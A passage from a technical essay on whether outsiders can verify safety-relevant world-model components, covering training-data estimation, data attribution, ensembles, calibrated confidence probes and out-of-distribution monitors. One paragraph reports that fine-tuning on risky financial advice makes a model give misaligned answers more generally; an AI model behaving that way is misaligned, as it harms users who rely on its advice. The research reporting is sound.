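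The researchers then used the quality of these linear formulas to predict how often a term appears in the training data. They fitted a statistical model on OLMo-7B, where they could count the true frequencies, and applied it to GPT-J, which was trained on a different corpus. For objects such as "trumpet", 65% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% for predictions from GPT-J's output probabilities and accuracy, and 31% for always predicting the average. When they fitted the statistical model on GPT-J and applied it to OLMo, only 49% of predictions were that close, compared with 41% for the average. Frequencies of pairs were even harder to predict, and the method barely beat the average when applied to OLMo.

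Some individual estimates were far off. The method estimated that the constellation Boötes occurred 974,550 times in GPT-J's corpus, 346 times the true count of 2,817. Princess Diana occurred 27,094 times, but the method estimated 5,826 when the researchers tested the fact that she was Prince William's mother, and 131 when they tested the fact that she was Prince Harry's.

A tenfold error is too large for most guarantees. In the kitchen example, if the share might be 0.5% instead of 5%, the limit on the error rises from 2% to 20%. The coverage form is just as sensitive, because a density ratio estimated at 20 could be 200.

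Word frequencies in the training data nevertheless help predict how well a model performs. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on public corpora and compared the word frequencies in each corpus with those in standard benchmarks. For models with 3.36 billion parameters, ranking three corpora by how closely these frequencies matched gave the correct order of model performance on all eight benchmarks compared. Almost every benchmark word occurred in every corpus, so checking only which words were present would not have distinguished the corpora. The team also filtered training text to match seven target benchmarks. Accuracy on those rose as the match improved, but average accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend. A verifier who estimated word frequencies could therefore predict roughly where a language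 model does well on average, which is useful for choosing a component but doesn't limit its error on any one input.

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin et al., 2025) tries to recover data directly from the weights. It compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and selects public web documents that would push the weights in the same direction. On a news classification task, a model trained on the selected documents reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly selected documents and 88% for the original data. This is the only one of these methods that returns actual documents. A verifier could establish the true outcomes for those documents and then use them as points in a distance bound. But the documents are substitutes for the fine-tuning data, so their distance from a new input doesn't show how far that input is from anything in the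 real corpus.

*WARP* (2026) likewise starts from a fine-tuned model and uses only the weights to recover the proportion of each domain in its training data. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) predicts the proportions of three corpora in models trained from scratch, but these models have at most 150,000 parameters. The video component in *Most of the Way There* is about 200,000 times larger.

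| Method | Access it needs | What a guarantee could use |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA, Hayes and colleagues | The model's loss on the item, and many similar models trained on similar data | Nothing beyond the item the tester already has |
| Entropy correction, Ke and colleagues | The probability of every token | The same |
| Merge order, Hayase and colleagues | The tokenizer's merge list, and sample text for each category | Shares of broad categories, if the tokenizer's data resemble the corpus |
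| Token position, Zhang and colleagues | The tokenizer's ordered vocabulary, and known corpora | Shares of single tokens, under the same condition |
| Linear formulas, Merullo and colleagues | The weights, and another model with a known corpus | Frequencies of terms, often wrong by more than a factor of ten |
| Document selection, Morris and colleagues | The weights before and after fine-tuning, and a large public corpus | Substitute points without measured outcomes |

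### Video models

*VidLeaks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a video was in a video generator's training data, using only the videos that the generator produces. Another AI model writes a caption for the video in question, and the tester prompts the generator with this caption several times. If the generated frames closely resemble key frames of the original and the results vary little between attempts, the video was probably in the training data.

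The team tested three open text-to-video models. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method found 12.6% of the members for AnimateDiff, 5.1% for Mira and 62.3% for InstructVideo. The InstructVideo result is far better than any reported above for text, but the benchmark has a weakness similar to that of the date-based ones, because all the non-members come from a different dataset than the members. The team trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart without querying the video models, and it reached an AUC of 0.68 to 0.82. For Mira, the classifier's AUC was 0.82 and the membership test's was 0.78, although the classifier had the advantage of labelled examples.

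The team argues that differences between the datasets cannot explain the results, because the test does best on the other two models, where the datasets are harder to tell apart. This is decent evidence that the test detects some effect of training. But a video model may also reproduce the general look of its training dataset, in which case the test could flag videos from that dataset that the model never trained on. Checking this would require unused videos from the same dataset. The detection rate also depends heavily on the caption. For AnimateDiff, the test detected 8.6% of members with the original training captions and 31.0% with captions from a different AI model.

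The team left out CogVideoX, HunyuanVideo and Wan because their training data are proprietary or undisclosed. Nobody outside the developers can check whether a membership test on such models gives the right result, yet these are the models a verifier would want to test.

No tested method appears to exist for estimating the make-up of a video model's corpus. Video generators usually compress frames into numerical codes learned by a neural network, so there is no merge list ordered by frequency. The method of Merullo and colleagues relies on facts with short answers, such as a musician's instrument. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes a technique that might be easier to transfer. The technique measures how often each category occurs in a model's generated text, then corrects these proportions with a formula that relates the training mixture to the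 model's loss. However, a text-to-video model generates what its prompt describes, so the share of kitchens in its output would mostly reflect how often the tester asked for one.

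## Tracing predictions back to training examples

A verifier cares more about the training data that shaped a particular prediction than about the corpus as a whole. Suppose the arm program's component gives a probability of 0.02 that a person will reach across the moving arm. That figure deserves more trust if it comes from hundreds of clips of people working beside machines than if it comes from three cartoons. Data attribution estimates how a prediction would differ if the developer had left certain items out of the training corpus or weighted them differently. With it, the verifier might also not have to choose an encoding, a metric and a radius, because an item would count as near whenever removing it changes the prediction.

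The most direct way to find a training example's effect is to retrain the model without it. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) calls this the gold standard, but doing it for every example takes too much computation. Cosmos 3's corpus has 400 million videos, so testing each one would take 400 million extra training runs. Influence functions, which come from classical statistics, estimate the effect from a single trained model.

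### The influence-function formula

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, give the standard derivation. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on item z of a model with parameters θ. Training on N items looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss. Now give one item, z_i, a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

(1/N) · Σ L(z_j, θ) + ε · L(z_i, θ)

At the old minimum the average loss was flat. The extra term tilts it, and the parameters move until the curvature of the loss cancels the tilt. With H for the curvature and ∇ for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each parameter, this gives

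change in θ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ ∇L(z_i, θ)

Leaving the item out corresponds to ε = −1/N. A prediction f therefore changes by about

(1/N) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z_i, θ)

The test gradient ∇f measures how sensitive the prediction is to each parameter. The training gradient ∇L measures how sensitive the training item's loss is to each parameter, and it is close to zero for an item that the model already fits perfectly. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, so it measures how strongly the whole corpus constrains the parameters. Its inverse is large in directions that few training items constrain, so a single item can change the prediction a lot in those directions.

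### A line through three points

An example with one parameter shows what attribution can reveal. Suppose a component predicts how far a mug slides, y, from the speed x at which the arm releases it, in convenient units. A mug at rest does not slide, so the developer fits a line through the origin, y = wx, to three slides recorded at x = 1, 2 and 3. Least squares gives

w = (1·y₁ + 2·y₂ + 3·y₃) / (1² + 2² + 3²) = (y₁ + 2y₂ + 3y₃) / 14

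The prediction at speed x is wx, which weights each training outcome y_i by x·x_i/14. At x = 2 the three weights are 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. At x = 10 they are 0.71, 1.43 and 2.14, so a one-unit error in the third measured outcome would shift the prediction by more than two units.

If every measurement has independent noise with a variance of 1, the variance of the prediction is the sum of the squared weights:

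(x/14)² · (1² + 2² + 3²) = x²/14

This sum is 0.29 at x = 2 and 7.14 at x = 10. Attribution therefore does reveal extrapolation here, and a verifier could, for instance, reject any input where the sum exceeds 1. The 14 in the denominator is the curvature of the total loss. In larger models the curvature is a matrix, which also gives Bayesian estimates of uncertainty.

But friction makes a sliding mug travel a distance proportional to the square of its speed. Suppose the true relationship is y = x² and the three measurements are exact, so the outcomes are 1, 4 and 9. Then w is 36/14, or about 2.57, and the prediction at x = 10 is 25.7, but the mug actually slides 100. The standard deviation of the prediction is √7.14, or about 2.7, so even an engineer who allowed three standard deviations would expect the mug to stop before 34, and would wrongly conclude that it would stay on a table that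 ends at 50.

The weights and the variance can't reveal this problem, because they depend only on the speeds in the training data, not on how far the mugs slid. They would be the same if the true relationship were a straight line. The misfit at the training points is only weak evidence of the problem. The line misses the three outcomes by 1.6, 1.1 and 1.3, and noise of the assumed size would produce a total misfit at least this large about 7% of the time.

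The influence-function formula is also only approximate here. It predicts that removing the slide at x = 3 will lower the estimate at x = 10 by 2.8. Refitting the line to the other two slides gives w = 9/5 and an estimate of 18, a fall of 7.7. The formula uses a curvature of 14, but removing the third slide reduces the curvature to 5. In a corpus of millions, removing a single item hardly affects the curvature, so this particular error mostly disappears.

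### Gradients and curvature at scale

The smallest GPT-2 model has 124 million parameters, so its matrix H would have about 15 quadrillion entries, far too many to invert. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) compares three ways to avoid inverting the full matrix. The crudest replaces H with the identity matrix and checks whether the test gradient and the training gradient point the same way. TrackStar, a method built for pretraining data, uses the correlations among compressed gradients. K-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates its part of H by combining two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with two million. EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, corrects the approximation with one more pass over the training data.

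The gradients also take up a lot of space, because each training item has its own and each is as large as the model. The software library *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a layer's gradient for one text is the product of two thinner matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and a text of 512 tokens, these two factors contain 4.2 million numbers in total, while the full gradient contains 16.8 million. Random projection then shrinks each factor to 64 dimensions while roughly preserving the similarities between gradients. This reduces the layer's gradient for that text to 64 × 64, or 4,096, numbers.

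With these techniques, the library runs several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four graphics processors. But each benchmark run attributed only 512 texts of 512 tokens, and Nvidia trained Cosmos 3 on about 76 million times as many tokens. Someone tracing many predictions can reuse the gradients computed for the training data. Bergson, another library, stores these gradients on disk in compressed form and searches them for the best matches to each new query.

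### How well the scores match retraining

The usual test of an attribution method is to retrain the model on many random subsets of its data. The tester adds up the method's scores for the items in each subset, then checks how closely the ranking of these sums matches the ranking of the retrained models' outputs. A rank correlation of 1 is a perfect match. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for 50 test texts, using 400 retrained copies of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles.

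| Method | What it needs besides the training data | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | A replay of the whole training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints from training | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The final weights | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final weights | 0.184 |

MAGIC differentiates through every step of training, and its near-perfect score shows that the counterfactual question can be answered accurately. But developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final weights, so outsiders can use MAGIC and SOURCE on their own fine-tuning but not on the developer's pretraining. For pretraining, they would have to use the methods in the lower half of the table, which also require the training data.

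Influence functions do badly partly because neural networks break the assumptions in the derivation. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss surface often curves downwards in some directions, where H⁻¹ doesn't describe how the parameters would settle after a small change to the loss. Engineers modify H to make it invertible, but *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) notes that the result approximates something other than the effect of retraining without an item. Influence estimates can also miss redundancy. If a corpus contains ten copies of a clip, removing one may change nothing even though removing all ten would change a lot.

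Another difficulty is that training on the same dataset yields different models, because developers start from random weights and feed in the data in random order. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes predicting how the whole distribution of outputs across training runs depends on the data, since a training example may widen that distribution without changing its average.

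Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the effect of a single example directly. To remove the randomness, they trained 32 GPT-2 models from scratch in groups that shared the same starting weights and data order. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 texts in a batch with a text containing a chosen passage of 194 tokens. Fifty steps later, the models that had seen a fluent passage predicted it better than their counterparts, by about 0.04 nats, for all eight random seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference. They could have missed a small one, since the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.025 nats for one passage and 0.079 for the other. An example that comes later in training might also have a larger effect on the final model. Still, for most items in a large corpus, leaving out that one item may change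 almost nothing. If so, a list of individually influential clips is a poor description of where a prediction came from.

Some of the error in attribution is avoidable. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that follow an example's effect through the later steps of training. Existing formulas describe plain gradient descent, but most developers use AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients. For GPT-2, correcting the formulas for AdamW raised the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing examples from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate. For the largest model tested, a Llama with a billion parameters, the corrected method reached 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only 0.28 at the highest.

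Most of the remaining error comes from treating each training step as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps that follow the example. Both are usually larger in pretraining than in fine-tuning, so predictions are probably hardest to trace to the pretraining data this way, and that data matters most to someone who adopts a web-scale component.

### Whether the top-ranked examples are the right ones

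A verifier might not need exact scores if the highest-ranked clips were reliably relevant. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this with facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland". They deleted the sentences that mention both Warsaw and Poland, and some that mention only one, then retrained the model. They kept the facts that the original model knew and the retrained one did not, since those must have come from the deleted sentences. Then they checked what share of the ten sentences ranked most influential mentioned both names. With the best method, the share was 35% on one corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one name.

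Those sentences may have helped a little, for instance by making "Warsaw" a more likely answer in general. The methods did better on some points of grammar, where up to 86% of the top ten sentences showed the relevant construction. For the agreement between "boy" and "himself", they reached only 30%, while a keyword search found relevant sentences every time. The models were small. Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that influential examples are relevant on average, but they also warn of "limited faithfulness". An average does not help a verifier judge a single prediction, such as one about a child beside a table.

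Different methods also rank training examples differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven language models fine-tuned for five tasks. Some methods used gradients, while others used the model's internal states, a separate embedding model or word overlap. The rankings from gradients had almost no correlation with those from embeddings. Methods of the same kind agreed moderately, and they were better at predicting which of two given examples another method would rank higher than at reproducing its whole ranking.

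Schoenegger and Roth worry that somebody could pick whichever tracing method supports the claim they want to make. For example, a developer who wanted to show that a prediction about hands rests on good footage of hands could try twelve methods and report the one that best supports this. Choosing the radius of a trusted region after seeing which value makes the proof work is the same problem.

### Removing the top-ranked examples

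If an item is responsible for a behaviour, removing it and similar items should weaken that behaviour. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested this on a version of OLMo 3 that they fine-tuned on 25,000 documents. They chose seven behaviours, such as using bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% of documents with the highest attribution scores, fine-tuned again, and compared the result with that of removing 10% at random. Removing the top-ranked documents was generally no better than random removal at weakening the behaviour, except for refusals of harmful requests. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", but removing the 10% ranked highest for this behaviour did not make the model use such phrases less.

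The methods worked where the source of the behaviour was narrow and known. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 harmless examples with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave more generally when it is trained on them, and then removed half of the mixture. The share of misaligned answers fell from 18.7% to 13.9% when they chose the half at random and to 12.2% when they chose it with EK-FAC. It fell to zero when they used another language model to judge each document, which requires no attribution to the weights.

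They suspect that most of the seven behaviours were already present in the model before fine-tuning, and that almost any assistant-like data brings them out. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone produced most of them. Anyone who adapts a foundation model for a robot would face the same difficulty. If the model learned to expect people to pull their hands away from its pretraining corpus, the top-ranked clips in the robot video used for fine-tuning won't show where that expectation came from.

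Luo and colleagues found a similar weakness in four language models with one to seven billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data as most helpful or most harmful to a model's tendency to say that it cannot answer. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. But rewriting the answers in these examples shifted the behaviour strongly in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did. The scores therefore identify examples where new training signals would have a large effect. This is useful for improving a model, but it doesn't tell a verifier how the original signals affected the model.

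One small experiment gave a better match. Berdoz and colleagues reversed the calculation by training the model slightly towards and slightly away from a generated text, then looking for the training passages whose loss changed most. For each of four generated sentences, they removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages and retrained from scratch. The loss on those sentences rose more than when they removed passages chosen by three other methods. The corpus had only two million tokens of literature, so 100 passages were a noticeable 0.6% of it.

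### Without the weights or without the corpus

In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), Zhang, Deng and colleagues tested how well an outsider can attribute predictions with less access to the model. They trained proxy models on the target's own training data, computed attributions on the proxies, and compared them with retrained versions of the target. For a ResNet-9 image classifier, attributions from a proxy with the same design had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the target's retraining results. Deeper, wider and smaller versions of that design scored between 0.28 and 0.32. A simple convolutional network scored 0.14, and a ResNet-18 scored only 0.10 despite its similar name. Training a proxy to imitate the target's outputs made its outputs closer to the target's but barely improved the attributions.

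An outsider who knows the general design of a closed model can therefore trace its predictions nearly as well as one who has the weights, although neither does very well. But all these experiments gave the outsider the full training data. Zhang and colleagues state that missing data "will largely (and more severely) break" the task, and leave that case out. They expect laws such as the EU's AI Act to make training data more transparent, but the summaries developers file under the Act contain no training examples to score.

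One of their results shows that the scores depend little on a model's training history. They attributed the outputs of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, using gradients from GPT-2 before that fine-tuning. The match with retraining was 0.18, slightly better than the 0.16 from the fine-tuned model's own gradients. This helps anyone who wants to select data with little compute, but it also means that a high score for a clip is not evidence that the developer trained on it.

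A verifier with the weights but not the corpus could still apply the formula to other data. *CUPID* (2025) uses influence functions to choose demonstrations for training robots, and one version estimates how the model's performance would change if the developer added a new demonstration to the training set. The builders of the arm program could use this to decide which new clips of hands and tables to record, which is probably their best use of attribution.

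However, proxy data cannot show what the original corpus covered. In the mug example, suppose the verifier knows the slope of 2.57 but not the three training speeds, and substitutes speeds of 8, 9 and 10 from its own recordings. The sum of squares is then 245 instead of 14, and the variance at x = 10 is 100/245, or 0.41, instead of 7.14. The prediction now looks like a safe interpolation, although the developer never recorded a mug moving faster than 3. The verifier cannot detect the mistake from the slope, because slides at 8, 9 and 10 could have produced the same line. The same problem arises with the matrix H for a large model. Because H is an average over the training data, a verifier that estimates it from kitchen videos will find that the model is well constrained on kitchens, whether or not the developer trained on kitchen videos.

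### Private attribution by the developer

Attribution therefore requires the training corpus, even though it was meant to be a substitute for it. The best reply is that only the developer needs the corpus. The developer already has the data, checkpoints and optimiser settings, so it could run the most accurate methods privately and publish only a certificate, for example that the predictions in a given set of scenes do not depend on just a few clips.

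Outsiders could check these attributions without trusting the developer. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) proposes a protocol in which an untrusted party with large computers calculates the attributions, and a checker with little computing power tests whether they are close to optimal through an interactive exchange. The data could also stay secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits cryptographically to a dataset and a set of weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can then request the value of any function of the hidden data.

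The main practical obstacle is computation. *ZKPROV* (2025) reports that proofs of the whole training process generally do not scale to large language models, and offers a less computationally demanding proof that a model's answers come from training on an approved dataset. That would establish which dataset the developer used but not which parts of it matter for a given scene. If full proofs became practical, a verifier might do better to ask for the distance from a scene to the nearest clip than for attributions. That distance can be used directly in a distance bound, provided that the developer also has a measured outcome for the clip.

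The reply does not solve the other problem, which is that attributions measure how much each training example influenced a prediction, not whether the prediction is accurate. Suppose the developer of the mug model certifies its prediction for x = 4, just beyond the fastest training slide. The model predicts a slide of 10.3, but the mug slides 16, even though the attributions are exact, the proof is valid, and the standard deviation is 1.07, barely more than the noise in a single measurement. An attribution certificate could justify refusing the input at x = 10, where the variance is large, but accepting the one at x = 4 would require releasing a mug at that speed and measuring how far it slides.

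## Uncertainty estimates from large models

A verifier without the corpus still has the component, and might compute from it a number u(x) that is low where its predictions are accurate and high where they are not. The trusted region would then be every input with u(x) at or below some threshold t, and the extra line in the arm program would become

```
        if u(frames, arm) > t: return UNSAFE
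```

To use this line in a proof, the verifier needs a relation between u and the error:

*Among inputs with u(x) ≤ t, the error exceeds ε with probability at most δ.*

Someone has to prove this relation or test it on inputs with known outcomes, and the weights alone are not enough for a proof. Suppose two tables look the same to the camera, but one is waxed, and a pushed mug slides three times as far on it. The component receives the same frames for both tables, so its prediction and u(x) are also the same. The prediction is wrong for at least one table, but the threshold either accepts it for both or rejects it for both. To rule out the wax, the verifier needs an assumption about the table or measurements from it. Methods for computing u(x) take their assumption from reference data, often implicitly.

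### Disagreement among models

An ensemble is a group of models that a developer trains on the same data from different random starting weights. Where the data settle the answer, the models should agree. Elsewhere, their random differences should lead to different predictions. The usual measure of disagreement is

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Take the stack of cups that falls with a predicted probability of 0.3. If all ten models in an ensemble give 0.3, both terms are 0.61 nats and the disagreement is zero, so the formula treats the fall as chance. If three models are certain that the stack falls and seven are certain that it stands, the average is still 0.3, but the second term is zero and the disagreement is 0.61 nats. An ensemble can thus separate ignorance from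 chance, which a single probability of 0.3 cannot do.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use a version of this formula to keep a robot arm out of situations that its world model has not learned. The world model compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts the next latent. They train an ensemble of separate predictors of the next latent on the same recordings as the world model. They then set the threshold using further recordings from the same source, so that familiar steps pass with a chosen probability. This limits false alarms but not how many unfamiliar steps pass, because they have no unfamiliar recordings to calibrate on.

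Someone who uses a component pretrained on web-scale data cannot train an ensemble on that data. They could train one on their own robot recordings, but disagreement among its members would then indicate how far an input is from those recordings.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested the method in cases where the world model was wrong. In one simulation, a car steered around an obstacle using a world model trained on 1,500 drives. They then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside it, and it stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. All the predictors had learned the same speed from the same drives, so they all predicted a position that the car had already passed.

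The hardware tests used a robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the ensemble's disagreement rose and the safety filter prevented many failures. When the camera images arrived two-thirds of a second late, disagreement stayed low because each late image looked normal. In a simulated task with a fragile vase, the ensemble raised too many alarms, and the robot often stalled.

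Cao and Bansal do better by comparing each predicted latent with the one computed from the next real image. When images were delayed, their method prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other methods. But they state that it is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. A verifier that checks the arm program before deployment can't use this comparison, because the next image is available only after the arm has moved.

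Disagreement is even less reliable in long simulations. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that long simulations from a widely used type of latent world model drift towards situations that the training data cover well. Disagreement then falls while the simulation moves further from what really happens. After 30 seconds, the arm program's component might be predicting an ordinary kitchen scene, on which any ensemble would agree, while the real kitchen contains a spill.

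An ensemble of predictors also leaves part of the model unchecked. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) divides a video world model into an encoder that compresses the image, a dynamics model that predicts the next latent, and a decoder that turns latents back into images. It notes that each can fail independently on inputs outside its training data. If the encoder omits a few fingers at the edge of the frame, every predictor in the ensemble starts from the same latent, which lacks those fingers.

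### Varying the weights or the random seed

Bayesian methods replace the ensemble with a probability distribution over the weights θ, given the training data D:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) · p(θ)

The right-hand side contains the probability of the training data, so nobody can compute this posterior without the corpus. Approximations need the corpus too. The Laplace approximation, for example, is a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. Its width comes from the inverse of the curvature matrix H, and H is an average over the training data.

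Engineers who fine-tune a component can compute a posterior over the weights they added, usually a small adapter, because they have the data used to train those weights. But this posterior treats the pretrained weights as certain. If the component learned in pretraining that people always pull their hands away, every sample from the posterior will start from that assumption.

Another method requires less computation and doesn't use the training data. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) applies it to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The method adds small random changes to some of the weight matrices and measures how much the resulting movements disagree. On a benchmark of shifted robot tasks, it detected failures better on average than the other methods tested, including repeated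 sampling from the unchanged model. The score measures how sensitive a prediction is to the weights, not how tightly the training data constrained them, so a prediction can be insensitive to the changes and still be wrong.

Repeated sampling needs the least access to the component. A tester runs it several times on the same input with different random seeds and measures how much the videos differ. This spread mixes chance with ignorance, as the single probability of 0.3 for the cups does.

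The spread among a model's samples can also be far too small. *CaliBench* (2026) compares video generators with physical processes whose true distribution is known, such as dice and roulette. It tested six models, including Veo 3.1 and Cosmos3-Super, on nine scenes, with 32 videos per scene from each model. In most cases the models put too much probability on a few outcomes, and Veo 3.1's dice always produced the same result. A tester who took agreement among samples as a sign of accuracy would wrongly conclude that Veo 3.1 can predict a die roll.

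Small samples are also likely to miss rare hazards. If the component gives a one-in-a-thousand chance that a person reaches into the arm's path, a set of 32 sampled videos will include this event only about 3% of the time.

### A video model that predicts its own confidence

Developers can instead train a model to output its own confidence. The most detailed attempt for video is C³, which *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces for robot arms. Its generator takes the current camera image and the robot's planned movements, and produces a latent version of the video. A smaller network, the probe, takes the generator's internal activations and outputs a confidence for each small piece of each frame. This confidence is the probability that the piece is within ε of the real video.

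The probe learns from recordings in which the real outcome is known. For each piece, the label y is 1 if the generated version was within ε of the real one and 0 if it was not. The penalty for a stated confidence q is the Brier score, (q − y)². If the piece is accurate with probability p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, so the penalty is lowest when q = p. Scores with this property are called strictly proper. One version of the probe uses a fixed ε, another assigns the error to one of several ranges, and the most flexible lets the user choose ε at run time. Training the probe does not change the generator.

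To test calibration, the team sorted the confidence values into 20 bins and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of pieces that were accurate. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of pieces in each bin, and the maximum calibration error is the largest gap. On DROID, a varied collection of robot recordings with several camera views, the expected error was 0.073 and the maximum was 0.174. The confidence maps also showed where specific mistakes occurred. For example, when the generator produced a nonexistent green object inside the gripper, the map marked that area as uncertain.

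The team then recorded 50 runs in a toy kitchen that it had altered in five ways: unfamiliar background objects, coloured lighting, clutter, new target objects, and towels or toys attached to the gripper. The generated videos got visibly worse, but the calibration errors were only 0.100 and 0.171. This is impressive, since confidence estimates often fail on unfamiliar inputs. However, most of the changes affected how the scene looked rather than how it moved, and the team chose gripper attachments that barely altered the robot's dynamics. We therefore learn little from the experiment about waxed tables. With only 50 runs, even if the probe had missed no serious errors, the true rate of such misses could be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence.

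A well-calibrated probe can still be useless for ranking pieces by how likely they are to be accurate. If 90% of all pieces are accurate, a probe that always outputs 0.9 has a calibration error of zero, but it gives a hand the same confidence as a tabletop. The correlation between confidence and error shows how well C³ ranks. On Bridge, the main set of robot recordings, it was −0.37 for the version with a fixed ε and −0.17 for the flexible one, and on DROID it was −0.15. Higher confidence therefore went with lower error, but only weakly. The variance among repeated samples tracked error slightly better, with a correlation of 0.42, but took much more computation.

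A verifier that needs a per-step error of 0.00001 cannot use confidence values that are off by 0.1 on average. More training might shrink that gap on familiar inputs, but there is no such assurance on unfamiliar ones, because the derivation above averages over the training distribution. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical guarantee holds only there. Relying on the probe therefore requires knowledge of the training data, which the probe was supposed to replace. Mei and colleagues had that knowledge because they also trained the generator on the robot recordings, but nobody adopting Veo or Cosmos would have it.

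Another reported limitation matters for the arm program. Because the generator works from a limited number of past frames, the probe can lose track of areas it had marked as uncertain over a long video. An invented object might start with low confidence and later become an accepted part of the scene.

### Distance in feature space

The remaining method measures how far an input is from reference data in the space of a network's embeddings. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

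d(x)² = (φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ)

where φ(x) is the embedding of the input, μ is the average embedding of the reference data and Σ is their covariance. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where the reference data vary little. More flexible methods fit a full probability density to the embeddings. All of them need a reference set, and it does not have to be the corpus of the network that computes the embeddings.

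The strongest evidence for such monitors comes from driving. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) used vision foundation models to embed street scenes from the public Cityscapes dataset, fitted densities to the embeddings, and tested whether unfamiliar images got lower density. The best combination was Grounding DINO, an object-detection model, with a neural network that estimates the density. It had an AUC of 0.95 for real objects lying on the road, 0.99 for objects pasted in by software and 1.00 for dense artificial fog. Older detectors that use a driving network's activations or outputs scored between 0.50 and 0.80 on the real objects.

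The monitor also picked out images that other networks handle badly. Keser and colleagues ran networks trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel of a street scene on images from India. For one network, the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged 43.6% across all the images and 49.4% on the quarter that the monitor ranked as most similar to Cityscapes. The ranking is informative, but the network still did badly on those top-ranked images.

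*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) reports a similar success with two-armed robots that handle cables in data centres. It compresses the camera images with a network from the Cosmos family, trains a small world model on the compressed images, and finds that the small model's uncertainty is higher in failures than in normal operation. Here too, the reference data are the builders' own recordings.

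Cohrs, Osika and colleagues, in *SHRUG-FM* (2025), ran a rare test in which the pretraining data are public. They mapped wildfire scars with a model pretrained on satellite images. When they grouped the scenes by landscape features such as elevation, the groups whose embeddings fitted the pretraining data less well also had lower accuracy. This supports using distance from the pretraining data as a rough guide to accuracy for groups of scenes, though not for single scenes.

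They also trained an ensemble of the final mapping stage and used the disagreement among its members to discard doubtful maps. This caught many bad maps but missed those for a set of images in which the model had found no scar. They had averaged the disagreement over the predicted scar, so for these images there was nothing to average. A monitor for the arm could fail in the same way if it checked confidence only around the hands in the predicted frame, because it would miss a hand that the component had left out.

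### The case against these detectors

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better versions of these scores will not solve the problem. People want to know whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Feature distance measures how unusual the network's embedding of the input is, and uncertainty measures how uncertain the network's choice among its known labels is. An input from a different distribution can still have an ordinary embedding and a confident label. Training a classifier on cats and dogs doesn't require it to learn the features that distinguish an airplane from both, so it may label an airplane as a cat with high confidence.

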